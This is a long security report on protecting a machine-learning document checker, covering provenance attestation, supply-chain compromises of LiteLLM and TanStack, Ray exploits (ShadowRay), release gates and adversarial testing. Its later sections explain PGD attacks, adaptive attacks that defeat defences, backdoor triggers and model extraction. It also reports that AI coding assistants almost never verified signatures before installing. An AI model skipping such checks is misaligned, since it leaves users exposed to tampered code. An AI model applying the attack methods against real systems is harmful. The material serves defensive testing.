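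The record of where a model came from is weakest between the training data and the finished model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds that current approaches cannot efficiently bind evidence about training data to the models trained on it.

### How Atlas links the steps

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a framework that records every step from raw data to release. It is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of attacks of the same name. The researchers, all at Intel Labs, assume that the cloud service training the model, the hub storing it and even its producer may be dishonest.

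A program called the attestation client runs alongside the pipeline. It hashes everything that enters or leaves a step and records what the step did, such as changes to the dataset, the training settings or the weights. The step runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine should not be able to read. At the end, the client signs the record with a key that the TEE generated, which produces an attestation, a claim that others can check.

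Each attestation also contains the hashes of its inputs' attestations, which links the records into a chain. In the example, the released model's record would lead back to the training run, and from there to the labelled photographs and the ResNet18 file. Replacing the dataset between labelling and training would break the chain.

The attestations go into a transparency log alongside the expected hashes of approved files and software. The log is a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the hashes of all entries in pairs until one hash remains at the top. Changing any old entry changes the top hash, so nobody can alter past entries unnoticed.

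When a later step takes in an artifact, a verification service first checks the signatures and compares the artifact's hash with the expected one. It then checks the TEE's evidence that the right software ran, and finally follows the chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

The researchers built a prototype on Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine learning pipelines. It uses Intel's TDX as the trusted execution environment and an extended version of Sigstore's log. In one case study, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, and followed it through to deployment. In the other, they fine-tuned versions of the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, on two base models.

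Training took less than 8% longer in all of Spoczynski and colleagues' tests, and most of the added time went to generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half. They call these measurements preliminary and give neither absolute running times nor the number of runs.

The case studies are good evidence that such records can fit into an existing pipeline with tolerable overhead. The evidence for security is weaker, because the researchers argue from the design and do not report attacking the prototype. Support for attesting graphics cards, which are used to train most image classifiers, was also limited. If a reviewer deliberately mislabels photographs before the first hash, Atlas will record the poisoned dataset without detecting the false labels.

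### Three attacks with stolen credentials

LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to many different language models, was attacked twice in 2026. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the first attack, in March, to an exposed API token (a password for programs). The attackers obtained the token through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build pipeline. They used it to upload versions of LiteLLM that stole login details from the machines that installed them.

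PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads before it blocked the files 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were live for only about 40 minutes. PyPI estimates from the download rate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was latest.

Provenance records could have exposed these files. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones issued to a project's release workflow, and it supports attestations showing that a package came from that workflow. An upload made with a stolen token would have lacked such an attestation. But LiteLLM adopted the system only after the attack, and attestations protect only users whose tools reject packages without them. Pinning the version and hash of a known good release would have protected users without any signature.

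The second attack, in May, defeated provenance checks. It started with TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and spread to more than 170 packages. A second *Security Update* (2026) from LiteLLM lists version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's Python package among the affected packages.

TanStack's build system ran code from outside contributors with the project's own access rights. Attackers used this to plant malicious code in a cache of files that builds reuse. When the genuine release job loaded the cache, their code took the job's identity token from memory and published 84 malicious package files. Each carried a valid attestation that named the correct repository and workflow.

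Signing therefore gave no protection, and neither did checking for the expected builder. The SLSA project says a Level 3 platform would have blocked the attack by keeping the builds' caches separate, while npm, the JavaScript package registry, provides only Level 2. The project is defending its own standard, but its explanation fits the attack. It also concedes that the standard doesn't cover the initial misconfiguration. A simpler check could also have raised the alarm, because new packages had appeared even though both release jobs had failed.

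According to Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), attackers compromised LiteLLM's release pipeline in October and used it to publish version 1.107.0 on PyPI and as a Docker image. This happened despite the move to Trusted Publishers. A signature added by the same pipeline probably would not have helped.

Comparing the package with its source code would have been more useful. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, did this and found three files that were not in the public source code and ran whenever any Python program started. Independent rebuilders routinely do this check by rebuilding the package from source on their own machines and comparing the result with the published one.

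PyPI recommends setting installation tools to ignore anything published recently, for example in the last three days, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. This delay would also have helped against the March files, which were gone long before three days had passed. Since July, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026), so a stolen token can no longer be used to add malware to an old, trusted version.

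### How many models have signatures and who checks them

The available counts show little signing of models, but they are old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21%. A year later, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website's "verified" mark and trust the hub's checks of its own contents. The share may well be higher today, because both studies predate version 1.0 of the OpenSSF signing tool, released in April 2025, and NVIDIA has since begun signing models in its NGC catalogue.

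The closest measurement of how often verification happens covers AI coding assistants rather than people. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports 2,114 trials in which assistants could consult signatures, attestations and bills of materials for research software. They opened any of these in only 16 trials and verified them in none. By the rule of three, the true verification rate could be at most about 0.14%, but the rule assumes independent trials, and these reused the same few assistants. The company should therefore build verification into the code that loads the model, so that the server cannot start without verifying it.

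Even users who do verify a model may be checking a different file from the one they run. Many people run language models in a quantized form, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, and often someone other than the original publisher converted the model. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none published enough detail for an outsider to recreate the converted file exactly. The person who converts a model can sign the result, but a dishonest one can also sign a tampered version.

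Better records would solve much of this. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai could not recreate any of the main 4-bit files from the published descriptions. After they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision used for each part, they reproduced seven of the eight target files on ordinary PC processors.

The document checker's phone app has the same gap, because compiling the model produces a new file with a new hash, which the signature on the original weights doesn't cover. The company needs to sign the compiled model separately and record the compiler version and settings. A second, isolated machine can then repeat the compilation. If the two results differ, the release should wait until an engineer finds out why.

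## Testing the pipeline's software and servers

The document checker's server package can have a valid signature and still contain a flaw that the company's engineers wrote or downloaded. The server can also be badly configured, even if the software has no flaws. To find these problems, a release goes through six kinds of test, in roughly this order: secret scanning, static analysis, dependency checks, fuzzing, tests of the running service and penetration tests. The early tests need only the source code and take minutes, while a penetration test needs a working system and skilled people and takes days or weeks.

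OpenSSF recommends automating such checks in continuous integration, which tests each change before it joins the shared code. Its guide applies this to data preparation scripts and pipeline code as well as to the model's code. For the document checker, the data preparation scripts deserve the most attention because they have access to 400,000 identity papers.

### Secrets and source code

A secret scanner searches files for passwords and access keys. It recognises many keys by their format, such as a fixed prefix and length, and flags other strings that look random. It has to search a repository's whole history, because deleting a key from the current version leaves it in the older ones. Engineers therefore have to cancel an exposed key as well as delete it.

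In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson describe an attacker who finds an organisation's key for BigML, a commercial machine learning platform, in a public GitHub repository. The attacker can then use that key to download the organisation's private datasets. Both researchers worked for X-Force Red, the IBM team that simulates attacks for clients.

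Jupyter notebooks, documents in which data scientists mix code with its results, need the same scan. They often start as private experiments. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, shows one that contained the login for an MLflow server in plain text. MLflow is open-source software that tracks training runs and stores models in a registry, and the login was enough to download them. A secret scanner misses keys outside the places it searches, and it can't stop an employee from giving a login to a fraudster.

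Static analysis examines code without running it. The analyser identifies where outside data enters the program, follows it through variables and function calls, and warns if it reaches a dangerous operation unchecked. In the document checker, it might find that the server copies the name of an uploaded photograph into a system command, which could let a fraudster hide a second command in the file name. The analyser can also flag every line that loads a pickle without restrictions.

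It raises false alarms when it doesn't detect that an earlier check made the data safe. It also misses settings outside the code and features that work as intended but shouldn't be open to strangers.

### Known flaws in other people's code

A dependency check lists every package in a release with its exact version and compares the list with databases of published flaws. Two flaws in Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many machines, show when this check works.

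The check would have caught CVE-2025-62593, which affects Ray before version 2.52.0. Ray runs the commands it receives as jobs. To keep web pages from sending jobs to a copy of Ray on a developer's laptop, it rejected requests whose User-Agent header began with "Mozilla". Scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that header. An attacker could combine this with DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the attacker's site and the local Ray address as one site. If a developer then opened a malicious page, Ray would run the attacker's commands.

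The fix for CVE-2025-62593, a flaw in Ray, came out on 26 November 2025, according to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), published by Ray's developer, Anyscale. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. A dependency check would have flagged the old version for almost nine months before that. A scan of the company's internet addresses would have found nothing, because the vulnerable copy was on a laptop.

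CVE-2023-48022, which lets anyone who can reach Ray's job interface run code through it, is harder to catch by checking version numbers. Rapid7's *CVE-2023-48022* names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, and includes Anyscale's objection that Ray isn't meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. No version removes the behaviour. Version 2.52.0 introduced login by token but leaves it off by default. VulnCheck, a security company, registered that default as a separate flaw, but the catalogue withdrew the entry because the default fits the vendor's security model, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). A checker that takes the listed versions literally will therefore pass a current copy of Ray with its login switched off. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-520*, the advisory for the browser flaw, attributes that flaw to the same long-standing decision to leave critical parts of Ray without a login.

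*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) gives a wider view of which packages cause trouble. It covers 93 threats, 26 from MITRE's ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. It also examines 854 machine learning repositories, using GitHub and a database of Python security advisories. A system built on the language model GPT-4o extracted attack methods and weaknesses from more than 300 articles.

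Vulnerabilities were most prominent in TensorFlow, the image library OpenCV, Jupyter Notebook and the numerical library NumPy. The dependencies behind the most severe vulnerabilities included TensorFlow, the Linux kernel, the text editor vim, the encryption library OpenSSL, and the image libraries ImageMagick and Pillow. The most frequent types of vulnerability were denial of service (making a program unavailable), poor input checking and buffer overflows (writing past the end of a program's allotted memory).

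Researchers search popular projects harder and so report more flaws in them, which means this ranking does not measure how dangerous each project is. The automated extraction also calls for some caution, since the paper lists GPT-2, a language model, among convolutional neural networks, the family of image models that includes ResNet18. The list is still useful for the document checker. Its server decodes pictures from strangers, so image libraries deserve quick updates and extra testing. The server does not need a text editor, so the engineers can remove vim.

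### Fuzzing image decoders and machine learning frameworks

Dependency checks find only flaws that someone has already published. Fuzzing can find new ones by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. To test an image decoder, for example, a fuzzer starts with a few valid photographs and changes bytes at random. If a changed file makes the program run code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further. A crash is the simplest sign of a flaw. Engineers usually also build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program at the first invalid memory access, even one that wouldn't have caused a crash.

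Fuzzing a machine learning framework with random bytes works poorly, because the framework rejects nearly all of them before doing any calculation. The fuzzer has to build valid models, in which each operator (a step such as a convolution or an addition) receives tensors of a shape it can handle.

Take a convolution, which slides a small window across a picture. For a picture of height h, a window of height k, a step of s pixels and a border of p added pixels on each side, the output height is

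⌊(h + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The first layer of ResNet18 has h = 224, k = 7, s = 2 and p = 3, which gives 112. Suppose the fuzzer adds a second branch with a 3-pixel window and wants to sum the two results. With s = 2 and p = 1, the second branch also gives 112, so the addition is valid if the widths and numbers of channels match too. With p = 0 it gives 111. The framework would reject that model, and the test would never reach the code that optimises it.

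In *NNSmith*, Liu, Lin, Ruffy and colleagues (2023) automated this for deep learning compilers, which turn a network into fast machine code. They wrote down each operator's input conditions and output shape. NNSmith starts with a single placeholder tensor and adds operators one at a time, either after an existing tensor or in front of a placeholder. A constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities, checks whether any sizes fit all the conditions. If none do, NNSmith drops the new operator and tries another. Solvers tend to return the smallest sizes allowed, so NNSmith also pushes them towards more varied ones.

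The next difficulty is recognising a wrong result, since nobody knows the right output of a randomly built network. NNSmith uses differential testing, which runs the same model and input through the compiler and a reference implementation and compares the outputs. Small differences are normal, because computers round decimal numbers and a compiler may add them in a different order. The test therefore needs a tolerance loose enough to avoid false alarms but tight enough to catch real errors.

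Some random networks also produce infinities or undefined values, which make a comparison meaningless. NNSmith uses gradient search to find better inputs, adjusting the numbers step by step to bring the calculation back into the valid range. The researchers reported 72 new bugs in TVM, TensorRT, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, of which the projects' developers had confirmed 58 and fixed 51. These include bugs of all kinds, and many would be of no use to an attacker.

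Differential testing misses an error that both implementations share. A metamorphic test needs only one implementation, because it checks a relation that must hold between two runs. For example, the document checker should give a photograph the same score, apart from rounding, whether it processes the photograph alone or in a batch of eight. A program can satisfy one such relation and still be wrong, so the engineers need to test several relations.

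The company should fuzz its image decoder, then compare the phone model with the server model on ordinary and generated photographs. It can leave most fuzzing of PyTorch to PyTorch's developers. Separate tests of the model's answers are needed to show whether forged documents fool a correctly compiled model.

### What ShadowRay did to exposed servers

Tests of the running service send it requests as customers and outsiders would. They can find an open port, a missing login or a server that gives one bank another bank's photographs, and a single request would have been enough to find the problem in Ray.

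In March 2024, the security company Oligo disclosed attacks that exploited CVE-2023-48022 and named them ShadowRay. In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a new wave by different attackers, who may have been active since September 2024 (*ShadowRay 2.0*, 2025). The attackers sent jobs to Ray servers across the internet and found the vulnerable ones by making them contact an address the attackers controlled. They then sent jobs that used Ray's own scheduler to run a program on every machine in the cluster, which gave them control of the whole cluster without exploiting another flaw.

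The attackers' main aim was to mine cryptocurrency. They limited the miners to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, and hid their use of graphics cards so that Ray's dashboard showed 0%. Infected machines fetched new instructions from GitLab every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, and the attackers were running from GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub removed their repository a week later, they opened another the same day.

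Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count covers exposed machines whether or not they were attacked, and includes some decoys set up by researchers, so the number of victims is unknown and presumably much smaller.

Sending the server a harmless job, such as one that returns the machine's name, from outside the company's network without a login would have found the weakness. The server should refuse the job or be unreachable. The company should repeat the test from an ordinary office computer, because Saglam notes that every machine inside Ray's network boundary is in effect authorised to submit work. Token login prevents machines without a valid token from doing so. These tests cover only addresses the company knows about, so it also needs an inventory of its servers, including temporary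 ones that data scientists start.

### What a valid login allows

In a penetration test, skilled testers try to break in and combine small weaknesses as an attacker would. They can find weaknesses that are not programming errors. Hawkins describes seven scenarios that the X-Force Red team had carried out for clients, and most of them exploit no programming error.

In one test, the testers found an access token for the client's code repositories on a shared drive. They changed a project file, and the training system fetched and ran it, which gave them control of a machine on SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning platform. In another test, they tricked a data scientist into approving a login on their device. They then replaced a model in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform, with one that ran their code when it loaded.

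Hawkins found that stealing a model from SageMaker requires only read access to SageMaker and to S3, Amazon's file storage. Replacing a model requires read access to SageMaker and full access to S3. The attacker doesn't need permission to change the registry, because the files it points to are in S3. A company that reviews only its registry permissions would miss this risk, but checking the model's signature before loading it would keep a swapped file from being loaded.

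These are again demonstrations by testers, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals do the same. A penetration test covers only what the testers try in the time available, and its results become more outdated with every release. The company could commission one each year and after any major change. Between tests, its own engineers can rehearse the known attacks with MLOKit, a tool X-Force Red published for this purpose.

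The table matches the weaknesses in these cases with the test most likely to find each one.

| Weakness | Test that would find it | Test that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| BigML key in a public repository | Secret scan of the full history | Dependency check |
| MLflow login in a notebook | Secret scan that includes notebooks | Fuzzing |
| Repository token on a shared drive | Penetration test, or a secret scan of the drive | Secret scan of code only |
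| Employee approves an attacker's login | Penetration test with simulated phishing | Every test of the code |
| Storage permission lets someone replace models | Review of permissions, then a penetration test | Static analysis of the model's code |
| Ray accepts jobs without a login | Request to the running service without a login | Dependency check |
| Browser flaw in old versions of Ray | Dependency check | Scan of the company's internet addresses |

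### AI-run searches and the time left for patching

AI systems can now read code, suggest where a flaw might be and write a program to test the idea. Defenders have an advantage with private code, since they can search for flaws before release and attackers can't see the source. Defenders also have the build system and the tests, which help them confirm a flaw and check the repair.

Checking false reports uses up much of the saving. Suppose a search of the document checker's code costs €400 and produces 50 reports, of which 10 are real (invented figures). If an engineer needs an hour for each report at €80 an hour, checking costs €4,000 and each confirmed flaw costs €440. A cheaper AI system would hardly lower that cost. If every report included an input that triggers the flaw, and checking took ten minutes, each confirmed flaw would cost about €107. The company should therefore ask for a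 working demonstration before an engineer reads the report.

Attackers gain most from open-source code, which they can search as easily as the defenders can. They need only one usable flaw, and wrong guesses do them little harm. When a project publishes a fix, they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. AI also helps them after they break in. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude from leftover comments and pointless output commands that a language model wrote much of the ShadowRay 2.0 code, which is plausible, though they are judging from style. The attackers also read the error messages from failed jobs on Ray's dashboard and corrected their code within the same campaign.

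Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they can also repair them faster. CISA officials, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, cite Verizon's annual study of data breaches. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. The figures show that organisations had little spare capacity to handle more reports, though not that AI caused the decline.

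CISA (2026) responded in June with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which orders federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them postpone the rest. The deadline depends on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether outsiders can reach the affected machine over a public network, whether an attack can be automated, and whether it gives the attacker partial or total control of the software. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations, which fit into a smaller table. Each cell gives the deadline for partial control, then for total control.

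| Machine open to the internet | Attack can be automated | No known exploitation | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade / next upgrade | 14 days / 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days / 60 days | 14 days / 3 days* |
| Yes | No | 60 days / 14 days | 14 days / 3 days* |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days / 3 days | 3 days / 3 days* |

\* The agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

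At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of vulnerabilities needed a fix in three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. A company with 200 open findings and the same mix would have two to fix in three days and 120 that could wait. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than this and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

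The directive doesn't bind private companies, but it will affect some of them through their contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government, requires providers to follow matching rules from 7 December 2026. Providers must assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. They may skip a full repair if reducing the danger first, for instance by taking a server off the internet, makes it unnecessary.

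### A release gate for the document checker

A release gate is a set of rules for deciding whether a version may go to customers. The company can use CISA's deadlines for published flaws and add its own rules for leaked keys, open servers and differences between the phone and the server. The company follows FedRAMP in assuming that every attack can be automated until someone shows otherwise.

| Finding | Blocks release | Who may waive it | Time to fix |
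|---|---|---|---|
| Working key in code or a notebook | Yes | Nobody | Cancel the key the same day |
| Server that runs jobs or opens the registry without a login | Yes | Nobody | Close access the same day |
| Flaw with a 3-day deadline | Yes | Head of security, if a temporary measure blocks the attack | 3 days |
| Flaw with a 14-day deadline | Yes | Head of security, until the deadline | 14 days |
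| Flaw with a longer deadline | No | No waiver needed | 60 days or next upgrade |
| Penetration testers reach photographs or the registry | Yes | Head of security and a company director together | 14 days |
| Phone and server disagree beyond the tolerance | Phone app only | Head of machine learning | Next app release |

The person who waives a finding should not be the one responsible for the release date. Each waiver needs a written reason and an expiry date, after which the gate blocks the release again. Deadlines for new flaws found by fuzzing or static analysis are based on the same four questions, even though these flaws are not in any catalogue.

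Suppose the secret scanner finds a working key to the photograph store in a notebook in a candidate release. The engineers cancel the key and check the access records for unauthorized use. The dependency check finds a flaw in Pillow that lets an attacker take total control with a specially crafted photograph. No one is known to have exploited it, but the server accepts pictures over the internet, so the deadline for fixing it is three days. The check also finds a flaw in vim. Outsiders can't reach vim, but the company has no evidence that the attack can't be automated, so the table gives a deadline of 60 days, although the engineers can delete vim in a minute.

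The phone and the server produce different results for 3 of 20,000 test photographs. At 50,000 photographs a day, that would be seven or eight disagreements. The server's result is final, so the head of machine learning can reasonably release the app while an engineer looks for the cause.

Blocking the candidate does not fix the version that customers already use. If the running server also has the Pillow flaw, the three-day deadline applies to it, and the quickest repair may be the release that the gate is blocking. The head of security should be able to approve an emergency release that removes a serious flaw and adds no new one, even if older findings remain. Phones take longer because customers decide when to update. The company can publish a repaired app within three days, but it also has to make the server refuse connections from the old version.

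## Testing the model under attack

A release can pass every software test and still contain a model that accepts forged passports, so testers have to attack the model itself. Four attacks matter for the document checker, and each requires a different kind of access.

| Test | What the attacker has | What the tester measures | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | The model's parameters, or only its answers | Share of altered documents the model still catches | A forgery passes after a change that a reviewer would hardly notice |
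| Backdoor (hidden trigger) | A way to plant training photographs or supply the downloaded weights | Share of altered documents that pass once they carry the trigger | One mark makes many different forgeries pass |
| Leakage of training data | A person's photograph and the model's score for it | How often the attacker correctly says that the photograph was in the training set | The attacker does clearly better than guessing |
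| Extraction through queries | An API account and a limited number of queries | Agreement between the attacker's copy and the original on new photographs | The copy is good enough to sell, or to practise forgeries on |

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) trace testing under attack back to studies of spam filters and fake fingerprints, long before today's image networks. They recommend reporting accuracy with and without the attack, and stating how many queries and how much computing the attacker could use.

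### Finding the worst change within a budget

Take a photograph x with the correct label y, and a model f. The loss L is a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. A common choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the checker puts the chance that a forged passport is altered at 90%, the loss is about 0.1, and at 20% it is about 1.6. The attacker looks for the change d that does the following:

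maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the budget. Image researchers often measure size as the largest change to any single colour value. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image models, sets the budget at 4/255 for ImageNet, the everyday photographs used to train the original ResNet18, and 8/255 for the much smaller CIFAR pictures (*VanillaBench*, 2026). Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each one by up to four levels.

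Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches for d in small steps. Despite the name, it goes uphill on the loss.

1. Start from a random change within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value one step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one.
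5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often hundreds of times.

For a step of size a, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give a formula that amounts to

d ← clip(d + a × sign(∇L), −e, e),

where "clip" is the return to the budget. Suppose a colour value is 120 and the budget is four levels, so it may range from 116 to 124. With a step of three levels, it first rises to 123. The next step would take it to 126, so the attack sets it to 124. If the gradient then changes sign, the value drops to 121. All the other values in the photograph move at the same time.

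Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters. A fraudster who sees only the API's scores can estimate it by sending slightly different versions of a photograph, or can run PGD on a copy of the model and hope that the result also fools the original.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the tester has found for each one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends choosing the best attack picture by picture. If two attacks each fool the model on 30 of 100 pictures, with no overlap, robust accuracy is 40%. Reporting either attack alone would give 70%.

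PGD may fail to find an adversarial example that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Certified methods can prove a lower limit, but they tend to need a lot of computation. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each picture, which would increase the document checker's load from 50,000 classifications a day to 50 million.

### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

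Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. PGD then fails to find those examples, and the defence looks strong. A simple check is to remove the budget. An attacker who may change a picture completely should always succeed, so robust accuracy should fall to 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tests classifiers that read marks on ballot papers, and one model kept 16% robust accuracy under an unlimited attack. The attack was at fault, so its results with a small budget were weak evidence of robustness.

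In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is finished, with full knowledge of how it works. Defences have a poor record against such attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three rounds of retesting, in which researchers got past ten of ten detection methods, seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference and thirteen of thirteen from 2018 to 2020. Tramèr and colleagues, who carried out the last round, chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the thirteen are not a random sample. But nearly all of the papers that proposed those defences had already included an adaptive test that proved too weak.

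*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) documents one such collapse in detail. The defence makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a special rule. It had done well against AutoAttack, the set of four standard attacks that RobustBench uses. The researchers then adapted PGD to the defence step by step, with a budget of 8/255.

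| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, calculated on a copy that averages the predictions instead | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

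The combining rule had masked the gradient. The attack used only existing techniques and replaced the rule with a plain average, which gave PGD a usable gradient. The resulting images also fooled the original defence.

The original evaluation also failed a check that needs no new attack. The researchers changed a copy of the model so that every test picture was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one for only 60% of the pictures.

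The results come from 100 pictures per dataset. With 11 correct answers out of 100, sampling error alone puts the true figure between about 6% and 19%, still far below 62%. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found a bug in an earlier version of the attack that allowed changes up to ten times the budget. The researchers now save the finished pictures and check them with a separate program, and the document checker's testers should do the same.

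AutoAttack can also fail because it optimises the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that adds a decoy class for every real one. During training, the model learns to put attacked pictures of a cat into the decoy class for cats, which the system then translates back into "cat". AutoAttack is designed only to push the real class's score below some other score, so it tends to move the picture into the decoy class. An attack that lowered the real and decoy scores together reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%.

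A model with hidden parameters still needs an adaptive test. One defence against attackers who can only send queries distorts the model's scores to steer them in the wrong direction. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) tested this defence with an attack that switched direction whenever it stopped making progress, and accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

A weakened defence may still be worth having. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) proposes a defence for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. An adaptive attack cut its robust accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2%, but the undefended model scored only 0.3%. Accuracy rose to 34.7% when the attack put more weight on avoiding the detector, so a tester should try several settings and report the lowest result. These figures come from the defence's own developers, and outside testers may well get lower ones.

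Adversarial training is the approach that has held up best. It runs an attack such as PGD during training and teaches the model to label the resulting pictures correctly. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, this method works poorly for large models, doesn't protect against other kinds of attack and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand, but AI has started to weaken that argument. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues report that an AI agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, while a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have improved greatly since those results in March 2025, so the company shouldn't assume that designing such attacks is too laborious for a fraudster.

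### Testing for triggers, leaks and copies

A backdoor is a hidden rule that the model has learned from poisoned examples, such as "a small star in the corner means genuine". Testers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of altered documents that pass when they carry the trigger (here, the star). A tester who suspects a particular trigger can add it to photographs and count how many pass, but usually nobody knows what trigger to look for.

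The tester can then search for a trigger by taking the same uphill steps as PGD, but the search must find a single patch that works on hundreds of photographs at once. Clean models can also be fooled by patches, so the tester needs to compare the result with those for models trained from other starting weights. A patch for the release candidate is suspicious if it is much smaller than the patches for those models or works much more often. This search would miss a trigger such as a colour tint or a particular surname.

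The tester should also train a deliberately poisoned copy of the model, for example by poisoning 40 of the 400,000 photographs, and confirm that the copy has learned the trigger. If the search can't find the trigger in the copy, a clean result on the real model is weak evidence that it has no trigger.

Membership inference is the standard test for leakage. Models tend to have a lower loss on photographs they were trained on, so an attacker can guess that a photograph with an unusually low loss was in the training set. For the document checker, a correct guess could reveal that someone has applied for an account at one of its client banks.

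Researchers often summarise the attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training photograph above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUC is an average, it can hide serious leaks. If the attack identified 1% of the training photographs with certainty and guessed about the rest, the AUC would be only 0.505, yet 4,000 of the 400,000 photographs would be exposed. Researchers learn more by setting a threshold at which the attack wrongly flags one unseen photograph in 1,000, then counting how many training photographs it flags.

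To test whether an attacker could extract the model, the tester poses as a customer, sends the checker a fixed number of photographs and trains a copy on its answers. The test set should contain equal numbers of genuine and altered documents, because the checker flags so few photographs in normal traffic that a copy that always answered "genuine" would agree with it 98.8% of the time. The tester should also train a second model without querying the checker, to show how much the answers contributed, and check whether forgeries developed using the copy fool the original.

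### When one defence weakens another

A company worried about all four attacks will want several defences. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing them in combination. The researchers began with 35 published techniques for resisting adversarial examples and poisoning, protecting privacy, proving ownership, making decisions fairer and explaining them. Eleven had no public code, four worked only on tabular data and six had bugs the researchers couldn't fix. They added 11 of the remaining 14 to the framework.

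Landseer sorts the techniques by whether they act on the data before training, during training, on the finished model, or at deployment. It runs each technique in its own container and reuses the steps that several combinations share. The researchers tested more than 700 combinations on ResNet-20, a small model related to ResNet18, using the CIFAR-10 image dataset.

Each run measures accuracy on ordinary pictures and a metric for each defence, such as robust accuracy or the success rate of a backdoor. The framework then compares these results with those of the same combination without one of its defences. It treats a change of less than 2% as negligible, 2% to 5% as moderate and anything larger as severe, and it traces each conflict to the smallest combination in which it occurs.

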